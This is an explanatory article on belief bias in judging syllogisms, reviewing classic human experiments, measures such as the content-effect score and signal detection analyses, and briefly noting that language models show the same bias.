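# Belief bias in judging arguments: how people and language models pass invalid reasoning with believable conclusions

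## What belief bias is and how it is measured

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, or invalid because its conclusion is not. Psychologists have reported it in people since the 1920s, and in the 2020s researchers began to find it in language models too. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, open their meta-analysis of the research with a standard example:

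> All flowers have petals.
> All roses have petals.
> Therefore, all roses are flowers.

Many people call this argument valid, since roses are flowers and nothing in the premises looks odd. But we know from the premises only that flowers and roses both have petals, not how the two groups relate to each other. Compare another argument with the same form (all A are B, all C are B, therefore all C are A): all dogs have lungs, all cats have lungs, therefore all cats are dogs. Its premises are true, but its conclusion is false. A form that can lead from true premises to a false conclusion is invalid, so the argument about roses is invalid too, even though its conclusion is true.

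An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, whatever the premises are about. "All fish can fly, all sharks are fish, so all sharks can fly" is valid. It is not *sound*, because a sound argument must also have true premises. A conclusion is *believable* if it agrees with what the judge already believes; some papers use the word "plausible" instead. Most of the research uses *syllogisms*, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three categories, built from "all", "some", "no" and "some are not". Syllogisms are rather artificial, but logic determines which are valid, so an experimenter can mark every answer right or wrong.

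To isolate the influence of belief, researchers keep an argument's logical form fixed and vary its content. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) gives two arguments as an example. In the first, all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. In the second, all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. Both arguments are invalid for the same reason, but people are much less likely to accept the one about professors. Belief bias is one kind of *content effect*, which is any change in performance that occurs when a problem's subject matter changes but its logical form doesn't.

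### The 1983 experiments

The usual way of measuring belief bias goes back to Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They crossed two features, so that every argument was either valid or invalid and had either a believable or an unbelievable conclusion. One set of their materials concerned cigarettes:

- **Valid, believable:** no cigarettes are inexpensive, and some addictive things are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes.
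- **Valid, unbelievable:** no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some cigarettes are not addictive.
- **Invalid, believable:** no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- **Invalid, unbelievable:** no cigarettes are inexpensive, and some addictive things are inexpensive, so some cigarettes are not addictive.

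The flaw in the invalid argument with the believable conclusion is not immediately obvious. In a world where the only addictive things are a few expensive brands of cigarette, and cheap cigarettes exist but are not addictive, both premises are true. The conclusion is false, however, because every addictive thing is a cigarette. Both this argument and the valid one with the unbelievable conclusion are *conflict items*, meaning items on which logic and belief support different answers.

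The experimenters had 32 other people rate how believable the conclusions were on a scale from 1 to 7. "Some highly trained dogs are not police dogs" averaged 6.44, and the same sentence with its terms reversed averaged 2.75. Across the materials, the "unbelievable" conclusions were rated only about one point below the middle of the scale, so they were doubtful more than absurd.

The 24 undergraduates in Experiment 1 had no experience of such tasks. Each judged four arguments, one of each type. Each argument was part of a passage of about 80 words written like a current affairs article. The students were told to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Two further experiments tested more people. The table gives the share who accepted the conclusion.

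| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In Experiment 1, the students accepted 69% of the valid arguments and 50% of the invalid ones, averaged over believability, so the effect of logic was 19 percentage points. Averaged over validity, they accepted 92% of the arguments with believable conclusions and 27% of those with unbelievable conclusions, so the effect of belief was 65 points, more than three times as large.

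The two effects also interact. When the conclusion was unbelievable, students accepted 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. When it was believable, the gap was zero. Psychologists call the difference between those two gaps the interaction index. The order of subtraction, and so the sign, is a convention that varies between papers. Hayes, Heit and Rotello (2014), in *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, subtract the believable gap from the unbelievable one and would get +38 here, while Trippas and colleagues do the reverse and get −38.

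An acceptance rate depends on both *discrimination*, which is how well a judge tells valid from invalid arguments, and the *response threshold*, which is how strong an argument must seem before the judge says "valid". Acceptance rates are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the view, held by many psychologists for decades, that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve. Researchers still dispute whether belief changes discrimination or the response threshold.

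The materials look contrived because Evans and colleagues designed them to answer an objection from the psychologist Russell Revlin and his collaborators, who had argued that much of the older evidence came from misread premises. On their account, people take "all A are B" to also mean "all B are A", then reason correctly from that misreading. So the 1983 arguments used only "no" and "some" premises, which stay true when reversed. For example, if no cigarettes are inexpensive, then nothing inexpensive is a cigarette. All the conclusions had the form "some A are not B", so a preference for conclusions that echo the wording of the premises could not favour one type of argument over another.

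With these controls, Evans and colleagues found a larger bias than Revlin's group had. Revlin's participants were right 83% of the time when logic and belief agreed and more than 67% of the time when they conflicted. In Experiment 1 by Evans and colleagues, the figures were 92% and 27%. They attributed part of the difference to the multiple-choice format of the earlier work. In one of the earlier problems, the answer that was supposed to conflict with belief was that some Arabian sheiks are not U.S. governors. This answer is logically correct but also plainly true, so participants could choose it without overriding a belief.

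Experiments 2 and 3 tested other explanations for the result. In Experiment 2, one group saw the premises without a passage and another did not have to explain its answers. Neither group did reliably better or worse than the rest. In Experiment 3, the instructions stressed that "yes" was right if, and only if, the conclusion followed, and repeated this at the end. People still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so it is unlikely that they had simply misunderstood the question.

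The famous 92% acceptance rate for invalid arguments with believable conclusions comes from Experiment 1, where 22 of 24 students accepted such an argument. The larger experiments found rates of 66% and 67%, so the effect is solid, but Experiment 1 shows it at its most extreme. Rejections of valid arguments are also hard to interpret. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so someone who rejects it may be objecting to a premise rather than the conclusion. Evans and colleagues considered this explanation and, based on what people said as they reasoned, judged that it was not the main cause.

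### The content-effect score

Acceptance rates for four types of argument are awkward to compare across dozens of judges. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, reduce them to one number. They start from accuracy, the share of correct answers in each cell, and ask how much accuracy improves when belief agrees with logic. With A for accuracy:

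> content-effect score = ½ × [ (A(valid, believable) − A(valid, unbelievable)) + (A(invalid, unbelievable) − A(invalid, believable)) ]

The correct response to an invalid argument is to reject it, so accuracy on invalid arguments is one minus the acceptance rate. In Experiment 1 that gives 0.08 for invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 0.92 for those with unbelievable ones. The calculation runs:

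- valid arguments: 0.92 − 0.46 = 0.46
- invalid arguments: 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84
- score: (0.46 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.65

The same calculation gives about 0.39 for Experiment 2 and 0.50 for Experiment 3. A score of 0 means believability makes no difference on average, and a score of 1 means it determines every answer. A negative score is possible in principle and would mean the judge leans against believable conclusions.

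The score of 0.65 matches the 65-point effect of belief because the score is the average rise in acceptance when the conclusion is believable. It is also the gap between accuracy on items where logic and belief agree (0.92) and accuracy on items where they conflict (0.27).

A low content-effect score indicates good reasoning only when accuracy is also high. Someone who answers "valid" to every argument scores a perfect 0, because their answers don't depend on the conclusions. Someone who flips a coin also scores about 0. The score also hides the interaction, because it averages the effects for valid and invalid arguments. In Experiment 1, the average was 0.65, but belief distorted judgments of invalid arguments almost twice as much as judgments of valid ones (0.84 against 0.46). The figure for invalid arguments is the most relevant one for anyone worried about bad arguments being accepted.

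The organisers of SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition for language systems, addressed the first of these problems by combining accuracy with a closely related measure of content effect. The systems judged 960 syllogisms balanced over the same four cells, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one entry. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes another, gives the ranking formula as accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the content effect. A system's score therefore equals its accuracy when it has no content effect and falls as the effect grows.

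Studies of people and studies of models also tend to define believability differently. The 1983 experimenters asked people to rate how believable conclusions were. Bertolazzi and colleagues count a conclusion as believable if it is true in the real world. They built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, where there is little room for disagreement about the facts. That is sensible for a controlled test, but it leaves out the half-believed conclusions that the 1983 students faced.

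### The Wason selection task

In syllogisms, belief can pull people towards a wrong answer. People also fail when the content gives them no help, and the standard demonstration is a card puzzle that the British psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards on a table show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The task is to say which cards one must turn over to find out whether the rule holds.

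The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel. The K is irrelevant because the rule concerns vowels. The 4, which people wrongly choose, is also irrelevant because neither a vowel nor a consonant on its back would break the rule.

*Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) reports that only five of the first 128 students who tried the puzzle answered correctly, while 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone. Some still insisted that they had not needed to choose the 7, even after Wason had them turn it over and they found an A on the back. Training helps only to a limited extent. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians solved the abstract version less than half the time.

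Another version of the task keeps the logic but changes the cards. Each card represents a person in a bar, with their drink on one side and their age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older.

| Part of the rule | Abstract card | Drinking-age card | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If" part true | A | beer | yes |
| "If" part false | K | soda | no |
| "Then" part true | 4 | 25 | no |
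| "Then" part false | 7 | 16 | yes |

In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox of the University of Florida asked people to imagine themselves as police officers looking for underage drinkers. According to the magazine Nautilus, 75% correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old.

Realistic content does not always make people reason logically. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* notes that Griggs and Cox could not reproduce, with American subjects, the benefit that earlier researchers had reported for rules about travel and postage. The psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that the drinking rule helps because it is a social contract, not because it is concrete or familiar. The bar version also changes the task slightly, since a police officer looks for people who break a rule rather than testing whether the rule is true.

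A University of Sussex class handout, *Reasoning in the Wason 4-Card Selection Task*, reports that researchers have generally found no improvement on the abstract version among people who have just done a familiar one, and that most of them do not notice that the two problems have the same form. People therefore do not seem to learn a general rule about "if" and "then" from solving the bar problem.

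The selection task measures how performance differs between arbitrary and realistic rules. This is a content effect but not, strictly speaking, belief bias, because the task includes no conclusion to believe or disbelieve.

### Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning

The wrong choice of the 4 has often served as an example of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that would support a hypothesis and neglect evidence that could refute it. Another explanation is that people pick the cards that the rule mentions. Confirmation bias concerns which evidence people look for, whereas in a belief-bias experiment they are given the whole argument and only have to decide whether the conclusion follows.

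*Motivated reasoning* is closer to belief bias because it also affects how people judge arguments, but it requires a motive. In one study that Trippas and colleagues describe, evidence against people's stated religious beliefs sometimes strengthened those beliefs, which the participants had a motive to protect. Belief bias appears even when people have little stake in the conclusion, such as whether roses are flowers or whether some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. Asking for a disinterested reviewer may therefore reduce motivated reasoning, but it doesn't rule out belief bias, which requires only that the reviewer know things about the world.

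Having a person check a language model's reasoning helps most when the two tend to make different errors. Lampinen and colleagues found that the models they tested, all since superseded, showed the same bias as people on syllogisms and were more accurate when belief agreed with logic. If the model and the person share that bias, the person is also likely to accept the invalid arguments that the model is most likely to accept.

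A reviewer who behaved like the students in Experiment 1 would reject 92% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 8% of those with believable ones. That reviewer would reject half of a model's invalid arguments if they were split evenly between the two groups, but only about 16% if nine in ten had believable conclusions.

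## The view that people check less when the conclusion is believable

In the 1983 experiments, validity made more difference to people's answers when they disbelieved the conclusion. An obvious explanation is that people look for a flaw only when a conclusion seems wrong. Several theories of belief bias are versions of this idea, but they differ over how far people check an argument with a believable conclusion before they stop.

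This view is plausible because finding a counterexample, a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, takes effort, and people have no reason to look for one when the conclusion is believable. The view also explains how someone can find the flaw in one argument and miss it in another of the same form, without assuming that they are bad at logic or have a stake in the answer. It also fits a 1979 study by Lord, Lepper and Ross, which Evans and colleagues compared with their own result. In that study, people took research at face value if its findings agreed with their beliefs and criticised its methods if they didn't.

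Acceptance rates alone can't show which version is right. Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000) analysed 22 studies in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning* and concluded that such data are too sparse to distinguish the rival accounts. Researchers have therefore also recorded what people say while they reason, which parts of a problem they look at and how long they take.

### Four accounts of one argument

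The four main accounts differ on how someone comes to accept the invalid argument about cigarettes: no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes.

*Selective scrutiny* is the simplest explanation of belief bias. On this view, a reader accepts an argument concluding that some addictive things are not cigarettes because they already know the conclusion is true, and they don't test it against the premises. If the conclusion were that some cigarettes are not addictive, the reader would try to work out whether it followed from the premises.

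According to *misinterpreted necessity*, the reader first works through the premises and sees that they neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out. The argument is therefore invalid, but the reader treats the question as open and settles it with what they know about addictive things. In *The Effects of Belief and Logic in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Ball and Quayle (1999) defend a related account, in which people fall back on belief when a problem overloads their working memory (the limited capacity for holding information in mind while using it) and leaves them unsure.

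According to the *mental models* theory, people reason by imagining a situation in which the premises hold. Here the reader might imagine some cheap cigarettes that are not addictive and some expensive whisky that is. The whisky is addictive and not a cigarette, so the conclusion is true in this situation. A reader who believes the conclusion stops there, while one who disbelieves it keeps looking and may find the counterexample, in which the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes.

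In the *selective processing* account, as Stupple and Ball (2008) describe it in *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning*, people start out inclined to accept believable conclusions and reject unbelievable ones, and some simply answer that way. Those who reason further try to build only one model. If they believe the conclusion, they look for a situation that supports it, such as the one with the whisky. If they disbelieve it, they look for a situation that refutes it. Belief therefore affects what people look for from the start, whereas in the mental models theory it affects when they stop looking.

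The table shows what each account predicts for a person who otherwise makes no mistakes.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective scrutiny | accepts unchecked | checks, then accepts | accepts unchecked | checks, then rejects |
| Misinterpreted necessity | accepts on logic | accepts on logic | accepts on belief | rejects on belief |
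| Mental models | accepts after one model | searches further, then accepts | accepts after one model | searches further, then rejects |
| Selective processing | accepts | inclined to reject, but finds no refutation | accepts | rejects |

All four accounts make the same predictions for invalid arguments, so acceptance rates are a poor way to tell them apart. In their pure forms, they also imply that people accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion as readily as a valid one. That happened in Experiment 1 in 1983 but not in the two larger experiments, so some people must have been checking.

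The accounts differ in how well they explain why the 1983 participants often rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Selective processing attributes these rejections to an initial inclination to reject such conclusions, and selective scrutiny can attribute them to mistakes in checking. The rejections are harder to explain if belief matters only when the premises leave the question open, or only when there are further models to search. Ball and Quayle complain that supporters of the mental models theory had to add a "conclusion filter" to explain belief effects on problems with only one model.

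The theories also differ in how long they predict people will spend on the premises. Selective scrutiny and the mental models theory both predict more time when the conclusion is unbelievable. Misinterpreted necessity predicts that people will feel more certain about valid arguments and answer them faster. Selective processing predicts no overall effect of believability on time, because people search whether or not the conclusion is believable.

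### What people said as they reasoned

In 1983, Evans and colleagues recorded 48 people thinking aloud and grouped their responses by the order in which they mentioned the premises and the conclusion. Some mentioned only the conclusion, some mentioned the conclusion and then a premise, and others went from the premises to the conclusion. The table gives the share of answers that followed belief on the two kinds of conflict item.

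| | Conclusion only | Conclusion, then premises | Premises, then conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, unbelievable | 70% | 48% | 30% |
| Invalid, believable | 73% | 78% | 54% |

People who started from the premises were less biased, but more than half of them still accepted the invalid argument when they believed its conclusion.

Selective scrutiny implies that people who start with the conclusion should go on to the premises more often when they disbelieve it. They did so only slightly more often: the share who went on to the premises rose from 27% for believable conclusions to 31% for unbelievable ones, while the share who mentioned the conclusion alone fell from 43% to 38%. Evans and colleagues judged this shift much too small to explain the difference in acceptance rates. Even among people who went from a believable conclusion to the premises of an invalid argument, 78% accepted the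 argument. Evans and colleagues therefore argued against selective scrutiny in the same paper that introduced it. They preferred to explain the results by misinterpreted necessity and the possibility that participants believed the believable conclusions more firmly than they disbelieved the others.

People's comments may not show how they reached their answers, though. Across the three experiments, people who accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises 68% of the time, compared with 19% for those who rejected it. Those who rejected it were more likely to bring in irrelevant information (63% against 26%). This could be the reasoning that led them to reject the argument or a justification they made up afterwards, and Evans and colleagues thought it was some of both. Ball and Quayle also raise the doubt that people may stop talking when a problem gets hard,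 which is when their reasoning would be most informative.

### Conclusions that the premises rule out

Newstead, Pollard and colleagues found a way to test the accounts without relying on what people say, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (1992). In the 1983 materials, the invalid conclusions were always possible given the premises. In *determinate* problems, the premises either prove the conclusion or rule it out. For example, if no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, it cannot be true that all cigarettes are addictive, however believable that is.

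If people accept believable conclusions without looking at the premises, they should accept a believable conclusion even when the premises rule it out. The misinterpreted necessity account predicts that they will reject it, because it holds that people rely on belief only when the premises leave the conclusion undecided. In their first two experiments, Newstead and colleagues used only determinate problems, in which the premises either prove the conclusion or rule it out, and the interaction between logic and belief disappeared. This is strong evidence against the simple form of selective scrutiny.

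The mental models theory can explain the result equally well, since the first model anyone builds already shows that the conclusion is false. Three more experiments favoured this theory over misinterpreted necessity. Newstead and colleagues concluded that people build a model of the premises but fail to build alternatives if a believable conclusion fits the first one. That leaves a weaker and more plausible version of the view, in which people check a believable conclusion once and then stop.

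### Where people look, and for how long

Ball and Quayle tracked the eye movements of 20 psychology students at the University of Derby, with usable recordings from 17. If people search for further models only when they disbelieve a conclusion, they should spend longer rereading the premises after an unbelievable conclusion than after a believable one. The researchers found no such effect. The students spent more time on the premises after reading the conclusion than before when the argument was invalid, but not when it was valid. However, with 17 people and one critical problem of each type, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of belief.

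In a later eye-tracking experiment, reported in *Effects of belief and logic on syllogistic reasoning*, Ball, Phillips and colleagues (2006) found a larger role for belief. They concluded that believability affects how people build a model, as selective processing implies, and not whether they then look for a refutation. But Stupple and Ball point out that the valid arguments always had a "some" premise followed by a "no" premise, and the invalid ones had the reverse, so an apparent effect of validity might be an effect of premise order. The 1999 experiment had the same flaw.

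Stupple and Ball corrected this in an experiment with 48 undergraduates, who each judged 16 arguments. To time how long participants viewed each part, a computer hid the premises and the conclusion until they clicked on them, and hid them again when the mouse moved away. Half the arguments had their terms in an order that people find harder to follow. The table gives the share of conclusions that participants accepted.

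| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier order | 76% | 72% | 71% | 36% |
| Harder order | 88% | 60% | 61% | 25% |

The overall effect of belief rose from about 20 percentage points on the easier problems to about 32 on the harder ones. The selective scrutiny account predicts that harder problems will produce more random mistakes during checking but no more bias. Most other accounts predict the increase in bias, because people whose reasoning fails have to answer some other way. But they also predict that validity will matter less on the harder problems, and Stupple and Ball found no reliable sign of that, so the results only partly support these accounts.

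Participants spent longest on the premises when logic and belief disagreed. They did not spend longer just because the conclusion was unbelievable. When the conclusion was believable, they spent longer on the premises of invalid arguments than on those of valid ones. If people accepted believable conclusions without checking the argument, the two should have taken the same time. Stupple and Ball add that in a 2003 experiment by Valerie Thompson and her colleagues, people spent more time on problems with believable conclusions, the opposite of what selective scrutiny predicts.

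So people do not reliably spend less time on arguments they are inclined to accept. If they check less, it must be by looking for fewer ways the conclusion could be false.

### Fast belief and slow logic

Many psychologists explain belief bias with *dual-process theory*, which distinguishes quick processes that run by themselves from slower ones that depend on working memory. Evans and Stanovich (2013) favour a version in which the quick processes supply a default answer that stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. In the cigarette argument, the quick answer is "yes, some addictive things aren't cigarettes", and whether a person corrects it depends on their time, ability and inclination to reason.

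This view predicts more bias when people are in a hurry. Stupple and Ball cite a 2005 experiment by Evans and Curtis-Holmes in which participants who had to answer within ten seconds showed more belief bias and gave fewer logically correct answers than those without a limit. *When logic and belief collide* (Stupple, Ball and colleagues, 2011) divided people into three groups by how often they gave the logical answer. The group with the fewest logical answers and the most bias answered quickly, which is consistent with this view. The response times in *Belief bias in deductive reasoning with syllogisms* also fit a serial model, in which one process follows the other.

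The effect of time pressure on belief bias shows that people need time to reason correctly about syllogisms. It is weaker evidence that they reason in a fixed order. They might start the logical work only after forming a belief-based answer, or start both at once and run out of time for the logical work, which is harder. A deadline would increase belief bias in either case.

### When logic interferes with belief

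Asking people about believability instead of validity can separate the two possibilities. If belief always comes first, the logic of an argument should not affect their answers. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, tested this in two experiments, with 45 and 84 students. The students judged validity on half the problems and believability on the other half, and learned which to judge only when the conclusion appeared.

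One problem gave the premises "If a child is happy, then it cries" and "A child is happy", and participants judged whether it follows that the child cries. Logically it does, but the answer based on belief is no. This form of argument (if p then q; p; so q) is *modus ponens*, and almost everyone finds it easy. The first experiment also used *modus tollens* (if p then q; not q; so not p), which is harder. The second used simple and complex syllogisms. The table shows how accuracy fell when logic and belief disagreed.

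| | Judging believability | Judging validity |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 93% to 63% | 97% to 73% |
| Modus tollens | 91% to 67% | 86% to 69% |
| Simple syllogisms | 87% to 73% | 90% to 72% |
| Complex syllogisms | 85% to 76% | 71% to 50% |

On the easiest arguments, logic interfered with judgments of belief more than belief interfered with judgments of logic. The interference was about equal on the two kinds of argument of intermediate difficulty. On complex syllogisms, belief interfered more, and the students judged validity no better than chance when it conflicted with believability.

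Trippas and colleagues explain this with a *parallel-process* model. People start assessing the logic and the believability at the same time, and whichever is easier to work out interferes with the other. Stupple and Ball had reached a similar conclusion from their inspection times. A parallel model explains why people slow down when logic and belief disagree, since they have two answers to reconcile.

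The students didn't know which question was coming, so they may have prepared both answers, and the interference may have come from choosing between them. Trippas and colleagues reply that earlier experiments found the same interference when they compared people who had so far made only one kind of judgment. Preparing both answers also wouldn't explain why the balance of interference changed with difficulty. But the evidence for that change is weaker than the table suggests. The statistical test for it fell just short of significance in the first experiment and was far from significant in the second. It was significant only in an analysis that combined conflict items from both.

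The challenge is also weakest for the problems where belief bias is strongest. On complex syllogisms, students took 11.8 seconds to judge validity and 8.3 seconds to judge believability, and logic had only a small effect on their judgments of belief. Trippas and colleagues say that a few very able reasoners may have produced that effect, or that people may have responded to some feature of the wording that tends to accompany validity. They also accept that a fast default remains possible for problems like these. Their results rule out the claim that logic is always slow, but a person judging a difficult argument may still reach a belief-based answer well before a logical one.

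### Why the bias survives

Even if people can pick up the logic of an argument early, they may not use it. The psychologist Wim De Neys has argued for one explanation, which is that people often sense that logic and belief disagree but find it hard to suppress the answer they believe.

Several measurements support the claim that people detect a conflict between logic and belief. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate on conflict syllogisms. Students in the first experiment by Trippas and colleagues were also less confident on conflict items, averaging 2.35 on a three-point scale against 2.50 on the others. *Eye movements, pupil dilation, and conflict detection in reasoning* reports that conflict affected where people looked and how far their pupils dilated,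 even when they gave the answer that matched their beliefs. It is harder to show that they failed to suppress a belief-based answer, because someone may hesitate over an argument, find nothing definite wrong with it and reasonably go with what they know.

Another explanation is that the average combines different strategies. Some people may answer by logic and others by belief, and if more of them use belief, the group as a whole looks biased. The three groups in the 2011 study make this plausible, but people are not consistent enough for it to be the full explanation. In Experiment 3 of the 1983 study, each person judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Nine of the 16 who accepted one of them accepted the other, and so did eight of the 16 who had rejected it. A person's answer to one problem barely predicted their answer to the other, which suggests that much of the mixture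 is within each person.

Trippas and colleagues also mention a more radical possibility, that belief changes only the response threshold. If so, people would not be checking less when the conclusion is believable.

### What a reviewer would do

According to the accounts that have held up best, a reviewer who reads a flawed argument for a result that looks right either finds one reading of the premises on which the result holds and stops there, or never tries to find a reading on which it fails. The reviewer would have looked for a counterexample if the result had seemed wrong. Reviewers would therefore search least for counterexamples to the invalid arguments that look most acceptable.

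Part of this difference may come from extra suspicion of unbelievable conclusions. In *Necessity, possibility and belief*, Evans, Handley and Harper (2001) found that people had a marked tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions compared with neutral ones, and some evidence that they accepted believable ones more often. So a reviewer with no opinion about a result, like one who believes it, may check it less thoroughly than one who doubts it.

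The time a reviewer spends on an argument would be a poor guide to how well they checked it. Stupple and Ball's participants spent longer on the premises of invalid arguments with believable conclusions than on those of valid ones, yet still accepted about two-thirds of the invalid arguments. The accounts also suggest different remedies. If reviewers skip the premises, getting them to read the argument properly should be enough. But if they read the premises looking only for support, telling them to take more care could simply make them search for support more thoroughly. They would need to try to describe a case in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false.

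## The view that people check as well but accept more readily

The accounts based on checking are meant to explain why validity affects people's answers less when they believe the conclusion. On a rival view, people assess arguments equally well whether or not they believe the conclusion, but they accept a believable one more readily. Belief would then change the response threshold but not discrimination, which is how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. To decide between these views, researchers need a measure of discrimination that doesn't change when the threshold moves. The difference between two acceptance rates isn't such a measure, because it can change with the threshold.

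### Arguments as signals

*Signal detection theory* is a mathematical account of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence. Psychologists have long used it to study perception and memory. Applied to arguments, it assumes that each argument feels more or less strong to the person judging it. Valid arguments feel stronger on average, but some invalid arguments feel stronger than some valid ones. The person says "valid" when the felt strength exceeds the response threshold.

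The simplest version assumes that the strengths of valid and invalid arguments follow two bell curves of equal width. Discrimination is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. These strengths can't be observed directly, but the distance can be calculated from two acceptance rates. The *hit rate* is the share of valid arguments that the judge accepts, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of invalid arguments that the judge accepts.

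> discrimination = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.5 for 69% and about 1.5 for 93%. Proportions below 50% give negative values, so 31% becomes about −0.5.

Suppose invalid arguments have an average strength of 0 and valid ones an average of 1, whether or not the judge believes the conclusion. The judge uses a threshold of −0.5 for believable conclusions and 0.5 for unbelievable ones.

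| | Accepts valid | Accepts invalid | Gap | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable (threshold −0.5) | 93% | 69% | 24 points | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |
| Unbelievable (threshold 0.5) | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 |

The gap in acceptance rates between valid and invalid arguments is 38 points for unbelievable conclusions and 24 for believable ones, although the judge reasons equally well about both. With the lower threshold for believable conclusions, the judge accepts another 38% of the invalid arguments but only 24% more of the valid ones, because most of the valid ones already met the higher threshold. So the classic interaction between logic and belief can appear even when belief has no effect on reasoning.

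Anyone who measures ability by the gap between acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments assumes that the gap stays the same when a judge becomes more willing to accept arguments. This can't always be true, because a judge who accepts 69% of invalid arguments would have to accept 107% of valid ones to keep a gap of 38 points. Hayes and colleagues point out that memory researchers made the same assumption when they scored recognition tests by subtracting false alarms from hits, and that it rarely holds there either.

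### Straight lines and curves

In 2000, Klauer and colleagues had already used a different model to try to separate reasoning from willingness to accept. Winiger, Singmann and Kellen explain the model in *Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets* (2018). A person either works out whether an argument is valid and answers correctly, or can't work it out and guesses. Belief could affect how often people work out the answer, how often they guess "valid", or both.

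The model has three unknowns for each kind of conclusion: the chance of recognising a valid argument, the chance of recognising an invalid one, and the chance of guessing "valid". Two acceptance rates can't determine three unknowns, so Klauer and colleagues told one group that a sixth of the problems were valid, another that half were, and a third that five-sixths were. They assumed this information would change people's guesses but not their reasoning. They concluded that belief affected both guessing and reasoning.

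The two models predict different relationships between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate as a person becomes more willing to say "valid". If people detect or guess, the hit rate rises in a straight line with the false-alarm rate. If they compare strengths with a threshold, it rises steeply at first and then levels off. Researchers call a plot of one rate against the other a *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC.

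In 2010, Chad Dubé, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit plotted this relationship using confidence ratings. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 3, which gave six grades from a sure "invalid" to a sure "valid". The researchers could first count only the surest "valid" answers as acceptances, then all the "valid" answers, then the hesitant "invalid" ones as well. Each step shows how the participants would have answered with a more lenient threshold.

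The rates for believable and unbelievable conclusions followed the same curve. Dubé and his colleagues concluded that belief bias was purely a shift in the threshold, and that researchers had spent decades developing theories to explain an effect produced by subtracting percentages. Many studies had found the interaction, but Trippas and colleagues note that collecting more data would only have strengthened the mistaken conclusion, because the error was in the measure.

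Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied in 2011. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014) recount the exchange in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*. Klauer and Kellen argued that a detect-or-guess model doesn't have to produce straight lines when people give confidence ratings. They proposed a version that could produce curves, and it fitted the data better than the signal detection model did. In this version, belief affected reasoning as well as willingness to accept conclusions. Dubé's group answered that, according to their simulations, the new model fitted better only because it was more flexible. A more flexible model can fit random variation in the data as well as real effects, so a closer fit doesn't show that it is right.

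### Lower thresholds or stronger arguments

Klauer and Kellen also raised a problem with the claim that the threshold had moved. In the standard signal detection model, lowering the threshold for believable conclusions by one unit has exactly the same effect on the answers as making every argument with a believable conclusion feel one unit stronger. Discrimination is the same either way, but if the arguments feel stronger, then believability is changing how good the argument itself seems.

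To test these explanations, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, first had 38 students judge arguments with both believable and unbelievable conclusions. In a second experiment, 40 students judged only believable conclusions and 39 judged only unbelievable ones. If belief adds strength to every argument, people who see only believable conclusions should set their threshold to suit those stronger arguments, so the two groups should accept about the same share. If belief changes the threshold, the groups should accept different shares.

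The groups differed, and the effect of belief was equivalent to that in the first experiment. The researchers took this as support for a moving threshold, and Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) called the journal version *Belief bias is response bias*. The inference holds only if people set their threshold to suit the arguments they are judging. However, all the students first practised on four arguments about letters, such as M and P. They could have set a threshold then and kept it, in which case arguments that felt stronger would also have produced a difference between the groups.

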